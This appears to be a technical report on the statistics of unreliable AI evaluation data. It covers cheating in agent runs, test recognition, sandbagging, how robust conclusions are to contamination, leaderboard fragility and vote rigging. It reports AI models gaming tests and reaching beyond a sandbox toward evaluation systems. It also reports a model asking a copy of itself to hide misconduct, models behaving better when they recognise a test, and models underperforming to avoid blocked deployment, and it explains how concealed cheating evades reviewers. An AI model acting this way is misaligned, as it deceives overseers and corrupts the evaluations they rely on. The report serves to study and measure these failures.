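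When reviewers find no cheating in n runs, the upper limit on ε is about 3/n, so showing that ε is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean transcripts. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. At the 0.3% rate it found on Cybench, a random set of 300 runs would contain no successful cheating about 40% of the time.

These limits also assume independent runs. If the 300 runs are ten on each of 30 tasks, and a loophole affects every run on a task, the runs count as only 30 cases and the upper limit is about 10%. This can happen, as in CVE-Bench, where different models exploited the same few tasks. Choosing runs from as many tasks as possible helps avoid this problem.

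Software and human reviewers can divide the work. Suppose a program flags 50 of 1,000 runs, and people read a random 300 of the other 950. If they would recognise cheating and find none, at most about 1% of the unflagged runs are bad, or nine or ten runs. This check measures how often the program misses cheating on this evaluation, rather than relying on its performance elsewhere.

### Reviewer errors

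An evaluator can correct for reviewers' errors in much the same way as for those of an automatic judge. If reviewers flag a share w of all runs, catch a share s of the bad ones and wrongly flag a share f of the honest ones, then

ε = (w − f)/(s − f)

With w = 30%, s = 80% and f = 5%, the estimated share of bad runs is 33%. This corrects the total but doesn't show which runs the reviewers misjudged.

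Correcting for missed cheating lowers the bottom of the range for honest success. In the example of 100 runs, suppose the 30 flagged runs are only 80% of all cheating runs, and that every cheating run passed. Then there were about 37.5 cheating runs, and 7.5 of the 40 successes counted as honest were not. The range becomes 32.5% to 70%. The top stays the same because it already counts every pass. A false alarm counts an honest success as a failure, which makes the bottom too low and the model look less capable than it is.

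Hacking tasks are especially prone to false alarms because an action that would be cheating on the agent's own machine may be the intended attack on the target. CAISI's reviewer models made these judgements much more reliably after receiving the official solutions. Dreadnode's automatic judge, a version of Claude, overlooked cheating deep in transcripts of more than 100 messages. The researchers added a search for suspicious patterns, had the judge reconsider disagreements, and passed unresolved cases to a person. They did not test the judge's accuracy separately before the audit.

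To estimate s, an evaluator needs runs that are known to contain cheating. METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of transcripts for this purpose, in which people labelled runs with and without such behaviour. AISI likewise tested its monitor on examples that people had identified. Evaluators can also use tasks with no honest solution. The Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers created impossible versions of common benchmarks, which a model can pass only by cheating. The share of those passes that reviewers flag is an estimate of s, although cheating may be easier to spot on an impossible task than on an ordinary one.

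AISI once ran such a test by accident, when a setup mistake made a task impossible. The model was so persistent in looking for a way around the problem that it tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

### Concealed cheating

These methods estimate s from cheating that someone has already recognised. If models also cheat in ways that reviewers never notice, the true s is lower than the estimate and the calculated upper limit on ε is too low. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of open cheating and no concealed cheating. If half of all cheating is concealed, s is 40%, and finding nothing in 300 transcripts gives an upper limit of 2.5%. If 90% is concealed, s is 8% and the limit is 12.5%. Reading more transcripts doesn't show which limit is right.

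Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't reliably identify these runs. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They sometimes said the action was allowed, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, since it often contained nothing about the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

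Hidden tests can catch some cheating without using the transcript. CAISI suggests adding tests that the agent can't see, for example ones with different values from those in the visible tests. These would expose a program that merely stores the expected answers, but not a correct solution copied from the internet.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Distinguishing hidden misconduct from a real improvement would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide.

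## When most of the sample may be unrepresentative

A model that has learned to avoid detection may behave well whenever it recognises a test, and it may recognise most tests. Most of the sample would then be unrepresentative of its behaviour in ordinary use. At best, such data can narrow the estimate of that behaviour to a few candidates, and the evaluator needs a small sample of known origin to choose among them.

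### Why one half is the limit

Suppose 500 of 1,000 agent runs take about 10 minutes and the other 500 take about 60, and up to half of the runs may be contaminated. The agent may need 10 minutes, with a fault slowing down half the runs, or it may need 60, with a fault ending half the runs early. The data would be the same in both cases, so an estimator would give the same answer and be at least 25 minutes off in one of them. Collecting more runs would not show which explanation is right. If the split were 600 to 400 and at most 40% of runs could be contaminated, only the larger cluster could be the uncontaminated one.

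For a rate of yes-or-no outcomes, nothing special happens at one half. The identified range just keeps widening. In the running example, with 3% violations and unlimited data, it looks like this:

| Limit on ε | Mixture | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 to 3.2% | 0 to 8% |
| 49% | 0 to 5.9% | 0 to 52% |
| 51% | 0 to 6.1% | 0 to 54% |
| 80% | 0 to 15% | 0 to 83% |
| 97% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |

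With 80% mixture contamination, about 200 of the 1,000 responses are clean. The true violation rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 30 violations are among them, to 15%, if all of them are. Sampling error raises the upper end to 21% (the Wilson upper limit of 4.25% divided by 0.2).

An evaluator who is sure that the model never behaves worse in tests than in ordinary use can raise the lower end to 3%. That assumption needs evidence too. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may misbehave in a test because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

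As before, the mixture column applies only if recognition is unrelated to what the model would otherwise have done. If the two are related, the replacement column applies, and a rate of 3% in the test is compatible with a rate of 83% in use.

### A short list of candidates

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied what can be learned when only a share α of the data, less than half, is clean. They used *list-decodable learning*, in which the algorithm returns several candidates and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth, but doesn't identify which.

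The list can be short because every candidate must be supported by part of the sample. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) sketches the argument for bell curves. If a candidate is right, a share α of the sample comes from its curve. When the candidates are far enough apart, at least half of each curve lies closer to its own centre than to any other. Each candidate therefore has its own separate part of the sample, at least α/2 of the total, so the list can hold at most 2/α candidates, or ten if α is 20%.

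Charikar and colleagues don't need a bell curve. Their theorem for averages requires that:

- the clean outputs are independent draws whose standard deviation is at most σ in every direction
- the sample contains at least d/α outputs, where d is the number of measurements per output.

The contaminated outputs can be anything, and whoever writes them may have read the clean ones. The algorithm then returns about 1/α candidates, one of which is within an error of order

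σ × √(log(2/α)/α)

For α = 20%, this is 3.4σ, ignoring the constant. If the adversary can also choose which clean outputs to replace, the error grows by at most a factor of 1/√α, or 2.2.

For single yes-or-no outcomes the guarantee is worthless. At a rate of 3%, σ is 17 percentage points, so the bound is 58 points. It becomes useful for the rates of large groups, which vary much less. In groups of 1,000, σ is 0.54 points and the bound is 1.8. Suppose five contractors each deliver ten such groups, with violation rates near 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 15%, and only one contractor followed the instructions. Nothing in the data identifies that contractor, but the list has only five entries. (The earlier methods for groups needed the bad ones to be a minority.)

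A few trusted outputs can then identify the right candidate. Charikar and colleagues call this *semi-verified learning* and expect about log(m) trusted points to be enough to choose among m candidates. That figure doesn't account for how close together the candidates are. To decide whether the model breaks the rule 3% or 15% of the time, the evaluator could draw 50 trusted responses and pick 15% if four or more break it. The chance of error would be about 6% at most. Deciding between 1% and 3% with similar reliability takes about 500 trusted responses.

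Test recognition doesn't fit this setting well. If a model recognises 80% of prompts at random, every large group mixes recognised and unrecognised prompts, so none is clean. If it recognises some test formats and not others, some groups may be entirely clean, but groups with different formats also contain different prompts, so their rates would differ even without recognition.

### How often models recognise a test

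In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a study of covert actions by AI models. They found that the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 sometimes included remarks that a task looked like a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). In a March 2026 follow-up, OpenAI measured how often these remarks appeared during a part of o3's training that was meant only to improve capabilities and contained no alignment tasks. They still rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on alignment tests, while staying at zero on capability tests.

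Other figures come from Anthropic's publications, including its model system cards. The table gives them as reported by Li and colleagues, by Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026), and by Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (*The Evaluation Differential*, 2026).

| What the researchers measured | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
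| Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test, early and late in training | 20%, then 80% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mention a test unprompted | 11.0% and 2.3% | Donnelly and colleagues |
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6 identify a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% and 45.5% | Donnelly and colleagues |
| Internal signs of recognition on SWE-bench Verified | 26% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| The same signs on a test of destructive coding | 16% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
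| The same signs in real conversations | under 1% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |

The second and third rows come from AISI. The newer model was much better at spotting tests but mentioned them much less, so the rate of stated recognition is only a lower limit on how often a model recognizes a test. Asking the model can overestimate recognition, because the question itself may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have while it worked.

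Li and colleagues asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three companies' families, the newest model did best. Some of this skill may come from cues unrelated to testing. In a side experiment on real-use transcripts only, 11% of the variation in scores depended on which model had written the transcript, and all the judges found Claude's the most natural.

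Recognition of a test can also be present inside a model without appearing in its text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activations of each of six open models to tell test prompts from real ones. But an automatic judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses would contain such a sign.

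### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as usual, in which case the sample is representative. The best evidence that recognition affects behaviour comes from experiments that change it. In the September 2025 study, as Vishwarupe and colleagues summarise it, o3 behaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they inserted such reasoning. The researchers also found that training against covert behaviour made the models more aware of tests, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from that awareness.

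Results from other studies are mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one in which strengthening or weakening the internal signal changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another study they cite, adding or removing statements about tests had at most small effects on open models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a 2026 study of 37 open models, separates the questions of whether models detect tests, whether detection changes their safety behaviour, and whether the apparent detection is only a reaction to formatting.

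o3 itself shows how loosely the two can be connected. In several of OpenAI's tests, reasoning about oversight and grading became more common during training while the rate of misconduct stayed high. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, both fell between the end of that training and the released model, misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7% of samples and the reasoning from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing down what it noticed.

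No published figure gives the size of the gap between models' behavior in tests and in ordinary use for models in general. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example with invented numbers. If a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and recognizing the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%. A claim that it is below 10% is then false, even though the test seemed to support it. They also prove that an average score can't reveal such a gap. Over an equal mix of tests and ordinary use, a model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both.

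Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to judge an Anthropic model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Failing on purpose

A model may deliberately do worse than it could on a capability test. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of its research agenda, calls this sandbagging, or strategic underperformance. Sandbagging contaminates only the failures, whereas cheating for a higher score produces false passes. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and a share ε of all runs are deliberate failures, it could have solved between 40% and 40% + ε of the tasks. Without a limit on ε, the upper end is 100%, so a low score is weak evidence of what a model can't do. The 40 successes are still valid if the model didn't cheat.

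OpenAI and Apollo tested for this by telling o3 that it was being evaluated and that a score above some threshold would block its deployment. The released model underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at the end of the training stage described above. If the same share applied to the 100 tasks, the upper end would be 51%. That share may not apply, because most tests don't announce such a penalty.

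In a second version of the test, the researchers reversed the incentive, so that a score below the threshold blocked deployment. An evaluator can use the same design to look for sandbagging. If the model solves 55% of tasks in the first version and 62% in the second, the incentive accounts for the 7-point gap. The comparison would not reveal underperformance that occurs in both versions.

### Comparing transcripts by what they mention

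A common correction is to drop every transcript that mentions a test and compute the rate from the rest. This fails if most recognition doesn't appear in the transcripts. Suppose the model in the running example recognises 45.5% of prompts as tests but only 2.3% of its transcripts mention a test, as in AISI's figures for Opus 4.6. Suppose also that it never breaks the rule when it recognises a test. Dropping the 23 transcripts that mention a test raises the estimate from 3% to 3.1% (30/977), but the rate among the 545 prompts that the model didn't recognise as tests is 5.5% (30/545).

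The comparison can also show an effect that doesn't exist, because the prompts that trigger recognition may differ from the others in other ways. For example, an evaluation might have 500 prompts that stage an obvious temptation and 500 ordinary ones. The model breaks the rule on 5% of the tempting prompts and 1% of the ordinary ones, whether or not it recognises a test, which gives the usual 30 violations. It mentions a test on 40% of the tempting prompts and 4% of the ordinary ones.

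| Transcripts | Number | Expected violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a test | 220 | 10.2 | 4.6% |
| Don't mention a test | 780 | 19.8 | 2.5% |

The model seems to behave worse when it detects a test, even though detecting one doesn't change its behavior. With different numbers, the same mistake could make it seem to behave better.

Comparing responses to the same prompt removes this bias, but not the first problem. It may also introduce another bias if a longer chain of reasoning makes the model both more likely to mention a test and more careful. What a model mentions also depends on the situation. In the sandbagging experiment, reasoning about being evaluated increased over o3's training only in the version that rewarded a low score, although both versions told the model it was being evaluated.

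Detecting unstated recognition directly would help. Donnelly and colleagues built a model for checking whether current methods can do that. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that print the symbol § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop writing about tests in its reasoning. With a system prompt identifying it as a member of this family, the model printed the symbol on 99.7% of questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The original model wrote that it was looking at a test question on only 34.5% of them.

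The researchers next tried three kinds of method that read a model's activations without access to the symbol's meaning. None consistently beat chance at predicting when the symbol would appear. Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case because their model relies on conspicuous cues. The model also printed the symbol in 14.8% of real user conversations, so a model can wrongly believe it is being tested, and ordinary use may also contain some test-like behaviour.

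### Ordinary traffic as a trusted sample

The most direct trusted sample is the model's behaviour in ordinary use, which nobody can observe before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes OpenAI's closest substitute. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message and let the new model write the next reply. Since the prompts are real, they contain few signs of a test. The new model judged that it was being tested about as often as it did in production, and far less often than in conventional evaluations.

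Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and compared their forecasts with later outcomes. When the frequency of a kind of misconduct changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests made of deliberately difficult prompts. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

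The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a form of cheating first seen in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and the real environment, such as tools that behaved differently, so even real prompts can produce unrepresentative outputs. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

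This sample leaves out business customers, API use, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who didn't agree to share their data. The sample also has to be large. At 35 cases per 100,000, an evaluator needs about 28,000 replies to expect ten cases, and at 1.7 per 100,000, almost 600,000. OpenAI uses a language model to grade the replies, and a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would add about 10 cases per 100,000 to the measured rate. Situations that very rarely occur in ordinary traffic still require purpose-built tests.

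Outside evaluators rarely have access to such data. Williams and colleagues used a public collection of chats instead and found that the forecasts were weaker but still informative. Conversations with another company's model may carry that model's style. Li and colleagues found that this style still affected the test-likeness scores after they regenerated the last nine messages, and they recommend using conversations from the same model family.

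### What a large doubtful sample can add

Once a trusted sample exists, the doubtful one often adds little. If 6 of 200 trusted responses break the rule, Wilson's interval is 1.4% to 6.4%. The 1,000 responses with 80% mixture contamination gave 0 to 21%, which rules out nothing further. They would help only if the trusted sample were tiny. With no violations in ten trusted responses, the upper limit is 28%, and the doubtful sample lowers it to 21%. (Using both limits together has a guaranteed confidence of only 90%.)

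In theory, doubtful data can reduce the amount of trusted data needed by much more when each output consists of many measurements. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the average of 1,000-number embeddings to within half a standard deviation. Ignoring constant factors, this would take 4,000 trusted outputs without any doubtful data. For bell-shaped data with a known spread, a theorem by Chen, Compton and colleagues lowers this to about 40 when the doubtful sample is 20% clean. But their proof requires a doubtful sample whose size has more than 10,000 digits, and the theorem doesn't reduce the trusted data needed when each output is a single measurement.

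*Prediction-powered inference* combines two samples in a way that is practical today. It starts with a large sample for which the evaluator has only predictions of the outcome, then corrects their average using a small sample with true outcomes. As *PERRY* (2025), a paper on evaluating decision rules, writes it, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

The first sum is over N inputs with predictions f, and the second is over n inputs with true outcomes Y. The correction matters because intervals computed from the predictions alone did not contain the true value in any application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

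Suppose an automatic judge flags 4% of 10,000 responses from ordinary use. People check another 500 and find 15 violations. The judge flags 20 of these 500, 13 of them correctly. The correction is (15 − 20)/500, or −1 percentage point, which lowers the estimate from 4% to 3%. The standard error is 0.63 points, compared with 0.76 for the human labels alone, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts reduce it as much as about 235 more human labels would. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) confirms in simulations that the gain increases as outcomes become easier to predict.

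The method requires both a true outcome and a prediction for each input in the small sample. Both samples must also come from the same population of inputs. Human and automatic labels easily meet the first requirement, since people can label responses that the judge has also scored.

Behaviour in tests is harder to pair with behaviour in ordinary use. To treat a test result as a prediction, the evaluator must run the same prompts in the test environment and under realistic conditions, so a test sample and a traffic sample with no prompts in common won't work. If the evaluator substitutes the test sample's average for the missing test results, that average cancels out of the formula and the estimate depends only on the trusted sample.

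Even with pairs, the gain depends on how well test behaviour predicts ordinary behaviour. Suppose the evaluator runs 200 prompts in both the test and the ordinary setting, and another 2,000 only in the test. If the model recognises the test every time and never breaks the rule there, every prediction is zero, and the estimate is again the trusted average. If violations occur 3% of the time in each setting but independently, combining the results raises the standard error from 1.2 percentage points, for the 200 trusted results alone, to 1.75.

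## How much contamination overturns a conclusion

When people can't agree on a value for ε, the evaluator can instead start from a conclusion and calculate how much contamination would overturn it. The *tolerance* of a conclusion is the largest contamination share at which it still follows from the data. Readers can compare the tolerance with their own estimate of how much of the sample is contaminated.

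A conclusion can fail with far fewer bad values than it takes to break down the estimator behind it. In the earlier sample of ten task times, the median was 7 minutes, and it takes five bad values to move it arbitrarily far. But one bad value is enough to overturn the claim that the clean sample's median is below 7.5 minutes, because if one of the short times replaced a long one, the clean median was 7.5. The number of bad values a claim can tolerate depends on the margin by which the data support it, while the median's breakdown point is the same for every claim.

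### The claim that a rate is below 5%

Suppose the developer in the running example, with 30 violations in 1,000 responses, concludes that the true rate is below 5%.

Under mixture contamination, the clean rate is at most the observed rate divided by 1 − ε, as in the identified range. Using Wilson's upper limit of 4.25% to allow for sampling error, the claim follows as long as

4.25%/(1 − ε) < 5%, and therefore ε < 1 − 4.25/5 = 15%

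Replacement calls for a count of what the clean sample could have contained:

1. At a true rate of 5%, a clean sample of 1,000 contains 50 violations on average, with a standard deviation of 6.9.
2. A count 1.96 standard deviations below that is 36.5, so 36 or fewer violations in a clean sample rule out a rate of 5%.
3. Each replacement can have hidden one violation. With six replacements, the clean sample contained at most 36 violations, and the claim still follows.
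4. With seven it could have contained 37, for which Wilson's upper limit is 5.06%.

The tolerance is therefore 15% under mixture and 0.6% under replacement. In both cases, the claim fails once contamination could have hidden about seven violations. If the true rate is 5%, random contamination has to displace about 150 responses to remove seven or eight violations, while someone who chooses which responses to replace needs only seven swaps. Ignoring sampling error, the tolerances for a claim that the rate is below c are 1 − r/c under mixture and c − r under replacement, where r is the observed rate. The mixture tolerance is exactly 1/c times the replacement tolerance, or 20 times when c is 5%.

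A larger sample raises the tolerance, but only up to a ceiling. If violations stay at 3% of the sample, the figures are:

| Responses | Mixture | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15% | 0.6% (6 responses) |
| 10,000 | 33% | 1.6% (157 responses) |
| 100,000 | 38% | 1.9% (1,864 responses) |
| Unlimited | 40% | 2% |

The gap between the contamination models disappears for claims in the other direction, because both can add violations equally easily. If a critic concludes from the same 1,000 responses that the rate is above 1%, the claim still holds under either 1.1% mixture contamination or 13 replacements (1.3%).

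A tolerance is useful only with evidence about ε. If reviewers find no contaminated responses in a random sample of 300, the upper limit on ε is about 1%. This is far below 15% but above 0.6%, so it supports the 5% claim only if the contamination was unrelated to content. Reviewers would have to read about 350 responses without finding a replacement to rule out seven or more with 95% confidence.

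### The claim that one model beats another

Suppose model A solves 70% of its tasks and model B 65%, and the evaluator concludes that A is better. Contamination may have raised A's score, lowered B's or both. If a share ε of each sample may be replacements, A's clean rate is at least r_A − ε and B's at most r_B + ε. The ordering follows if

r_A − ε > r_B + ε, and therefore ε < (r_A − r_B)/2

Under mixture, A's clean rate is at least (r_A − ε)/(1 − ε) and B's at most r_B/(1 − ε). The denominators cancel, which leaves ε < r_A − r_B. If only one of the samples is suspect, the tolerance is higher. Ignoring sampling error, the results are:

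| Suspect sample | Mixture | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Both, with the same share | 5% | 2.5% |
| Only A's | 14% | 5% |
| Only B's | 7% | 5% |

Sampling error lowers these figures substantially. If each model attempted a separate set of 1,000 tasks, the 5-point lead has a 95% interval from 0.9 to 9.1 points. With both samples suspect, the mixture tolerance falls to 0.9%. Under replacement, the lead remains significant after any eight changes among the 2,000 results, an average of four per model, but nine changes can make it statistically insignificant.

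All of this assumes that contamination may affect the two models differently. Suppose instead that a search tool crashes at random in 20% of each model's runs, and every crash makes the task fail. The observed difference is then (1 − ε) times the clean difference, so it shrinks by a fifth but can't change sign. The sign stays the same for any ε below 1, provided that both models have the same share of contaminated runs and the same results on them. An evaluator who can show that a fault affected both models equally therefore has a much stronger case for the models' ranking than for either score.

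### Dropping the most influential data

Success rates are averages, so a formula gives the tolerance directly, but a leaderboard score comes from a statistical model fitted to all the votes at once, so the effect of a single vote is harder to see. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, devised a general method for finding the smallest share of the data whose removal would reverse a conclusion. Trying every subset is impractical. A data set of 400 observations contains over a billion sets of four, and checking them all at one second per analysis would take more than 33 years.

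The method gives each observation n a weight wₙ, which is 1 if the observation is in the data and 0 if the analyst drops it. The quantity of interest φ, such as the difference between two scores, becomes a function of these weights. Its derivative with respect to wₙ is the observation's *influence score*, ψₙ. A first-order approximation then predicts the effect of dropping any set of observations:

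φ(w) ≈ φ(all data) + Σ (wₙ − 1)ψₙ

Dropping observation n thus changes φ by about −ψₙ. The method computes all the scores from a single fit, sorts them, and drops the observations that most support the conclusion until the predicted change is large enough to reverse it. It then repeats the original analysis without those observations. If the conclusion reverses, that result doesn't depend on the approximation.

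For a plain average, ψₙ is the observation's distance from the average divided by the sample size. In the running example, the approximation predicts that dropping one harmless response raises the violation rate by 0.003 percentage points. For ten responses, the predicted rate of 3.03% matches the exact result to two decimals. But the approximation also predicts that reaching 5% requires dropping 667 harmless responses, when 400 are enough. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to gene data, also notes that the approximation works best for small subsets. It argues that a conclusion is not a concern if it holds until the dropped subset is too large for the approximation to work well.

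Broderick and colleagues tested whether removing a small part of the data would change published economics results. In a Mexican trial of small loans with about 16,500 households, the estimated effect on profits was −$4.55 per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one particular household changed the estimate to +$0.40, and removing 15 changed it to +$7.03, which was statistically significant. That estimate was noisy, but a trial of public health insurance in Oregon was also sensitive despite its small standard errors. For most of its health outcomes, removing about 0.5% of the roughly 22,000 people reversed the sign of the estimated effect. Some other results withstood the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

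Standard errors don't reveal this fragility because they shrink as the sample grows, while the effect of dropping a fixed share does not. Let Δ be the change that would reverse the conclusion and σ the noise, defined so that the standard error is σ/√N. Dropping a share α of the data can reverse the conclusion, according to the approximation, if

Δ/σ ≤ T

T depends on α and on the shape of the distribution of influence scores, and is at most √(α(1 − α)). For α = 1%, T is 0.027 for a bell curve and 0.0995 in the worst case. A result is statistically significant once Δ/σ exceeds 1.96/√N. With more than about 5,400 observations, that threshold is below the bell curve's 0.027, so a result can be significant and still depend on 1% of the data.

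A finding of "no significant difference" is more fragile. If the sample is large enough, dropping a well-chosen subset of any fixed share can produce a significant difference. Broderick and colleagues recommend treating fragile results as less likely to hold in a slightly different population, rather than discarding them.

### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to leaderboards. Its main data set contains 57,477 votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena. The votes date from the time of GPT-4, so the results don't describe today's ranking.

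They asked how many votes they would have to remove to push a model out of the top k. This happens only if some model inside the top k changes places with one outside it, so the program checks such pairs one at a time, starting with the pairs whose scores are closest. For each pair, it finds the most influential votes, removes them and recomputes all the scores exactly. It may remove votes on any models, not only on that pair.

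Dropping two votes, or 0.003% of the total, made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. The version that moved up to first had lost each of those votes to a model ranked far below it. The researchers showed both pairs of replies to a newer model, GPT-5.1, which predicted that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's reply each time. The votes could still be genuine, since the voters may have had unusual tastes.

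The table lists how many votes or matches were enough to change first place in each data set. Two sports are included for comparison.

| Data | Judge | Dropped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
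| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| Professional tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench was the only language-model leaderboard to withstand the loss of 1% of its data. Huang and colleagues suggest that it was stable because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert human judges, mostly graduate students. But it also compares only six models, and its leader may have been further ahead of the runner-up. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

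Every figure in the table is an upper limit on the smallest number of votes needed to change the ranking. The exact recomputation rules out false alarms, but a ranking may be fragile even when the search finds no votes that change it. The method adds up the votes' separate scores, so it can miss votes that have a large effect together although none looks influential alone, a problem known as masking.

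Losing samples at random is much less likely to overturn a conclusion than losing targeted ones. When Huang and colleagues dropped a random 1% of the human Chatbot Arena votes, about 575 votes, the leader stayed in first place in 77 of 100 trials. On every other data set, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials. Random and targeted losses differ in the same way as mixture and replacement contamination.

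### Whether near-ties matter

One can object that the two GPT-4 versions were nearly tied, so someone who picked the second-best chatbot by mistake would hardly notice. A few votes will change any ranking of near-equals. Basketball rankings are just as sensitive, and nobody concludes that the game results are worthless.

Huang and colleagues agree that small gaps make rankings fragile, and they tested how much of their result this explains. Removing every match involving the second-placed model raised the number of votes needed to overturn the leader from two to 38. Removing the models in second to fifth place raised it to 63, still only about 0.1% of the original total. The closest rival therefore explains why two votes were enough, but the leader's position remained fragile without that rival. First place also has commercial value that a practical tie does not, which is why companies submit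 their variants selectively.

For choosing a chatbot, though, the objection is largely right, and the evaluator can meet it by changing the claim from "A is better than B" to, for example, "A is at most 5 points worse than B". If both models solve 65% of their tasks, the results don't support the first claim, but the second holds even if up to 2.5% of each sample is replaced, ignoring sampling error. Arena similarly ranks one model below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap, so near-equals share a place. Changing the set of models in first place on that ranking took 29 votes (0.05%) instead of two.

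### Withheld and added outputs

A conclusion that survives every small deletion of outputs may still fail when outputs are added. Deletion is the right check when someone may have planted outputs, because deleting the planted ones restores the clean sample. If someone withheld outputs, restoring the sample requires adding them back, which deletion can't simulate.

In the running example, the claim is that the violation rate is below 5%. Ignoring sampling error, one would have to delete 400 harmless responses, or 40% of the data, to overturn it. But if the developer had held back 22 violations, those alone would be enough, because the complete sample would have 52 violations in 1,022 responses, or 5.1%.

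Deleting and adding samples differ even more in their effects when measurements are on an open-ended scale. Deleting any one of the ten task times leaves their average between 6.7 and 7.3 minutes, because none of them is extreme. Adding a single time of 1,000 minutes raises the average to 97. Broderick and colleagues distinguish their method, which only removes points, from classical robust statistics, which considers arbitrarily large changes to a data point. An estimator with no protection against planted values can therefore still pass their check.

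Leaderboards that let anyone vote are vulnerable to dishonest votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, ran simulations on published votes and found that adding a few hundred dishonest votes to about 1.7 million real ones could improve a model's rank. The platform already screened for bots and unusual voting patterns. Further defences reduced the manipulation in simulation but did not eliminate it.

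### Judges who err on unknown questions

The same reasoning applies when the doubtful data are human judgements. In *debate*, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, one AI argues for an answer and another argues against it. As they argue, they split the problem into questions small enough for people to judge. The method fails if people are systematically wrong about some of those questions and the AI systems learn to exploit the errors.

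UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes assuming only that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, without assuming which ones. In its version of debate, Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob may overrule the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a share ε of all questions. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors. A reply in the discussion of UK AISI's alignment agenda adds that the system should report that it is uncertain if some choice of the ε share would flip the answer.

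In effect, the protocol compares each conclusion's tolerance for errors with ε. Suppose a conclusion rests on 1,000 equally common questions and holds if most of the answers are yes. If people answer yes to 600, the conclusion still holds with up to 99 errors, so with ε = 5% the system would report it. If the conclusion holds only if all 1,000 answers are yes, a single error overturns it, and the system would report uncertainty.

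The share of questions that people get wrong, ε, depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about only 1 in 1,000 of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might steer towards that kind of question until it makes up most of the debate. A small ε for ordinary questions would then offer no protection. Developers can always observe which questions the debaters ask, but any limit on human error for those questions is still an assumption.

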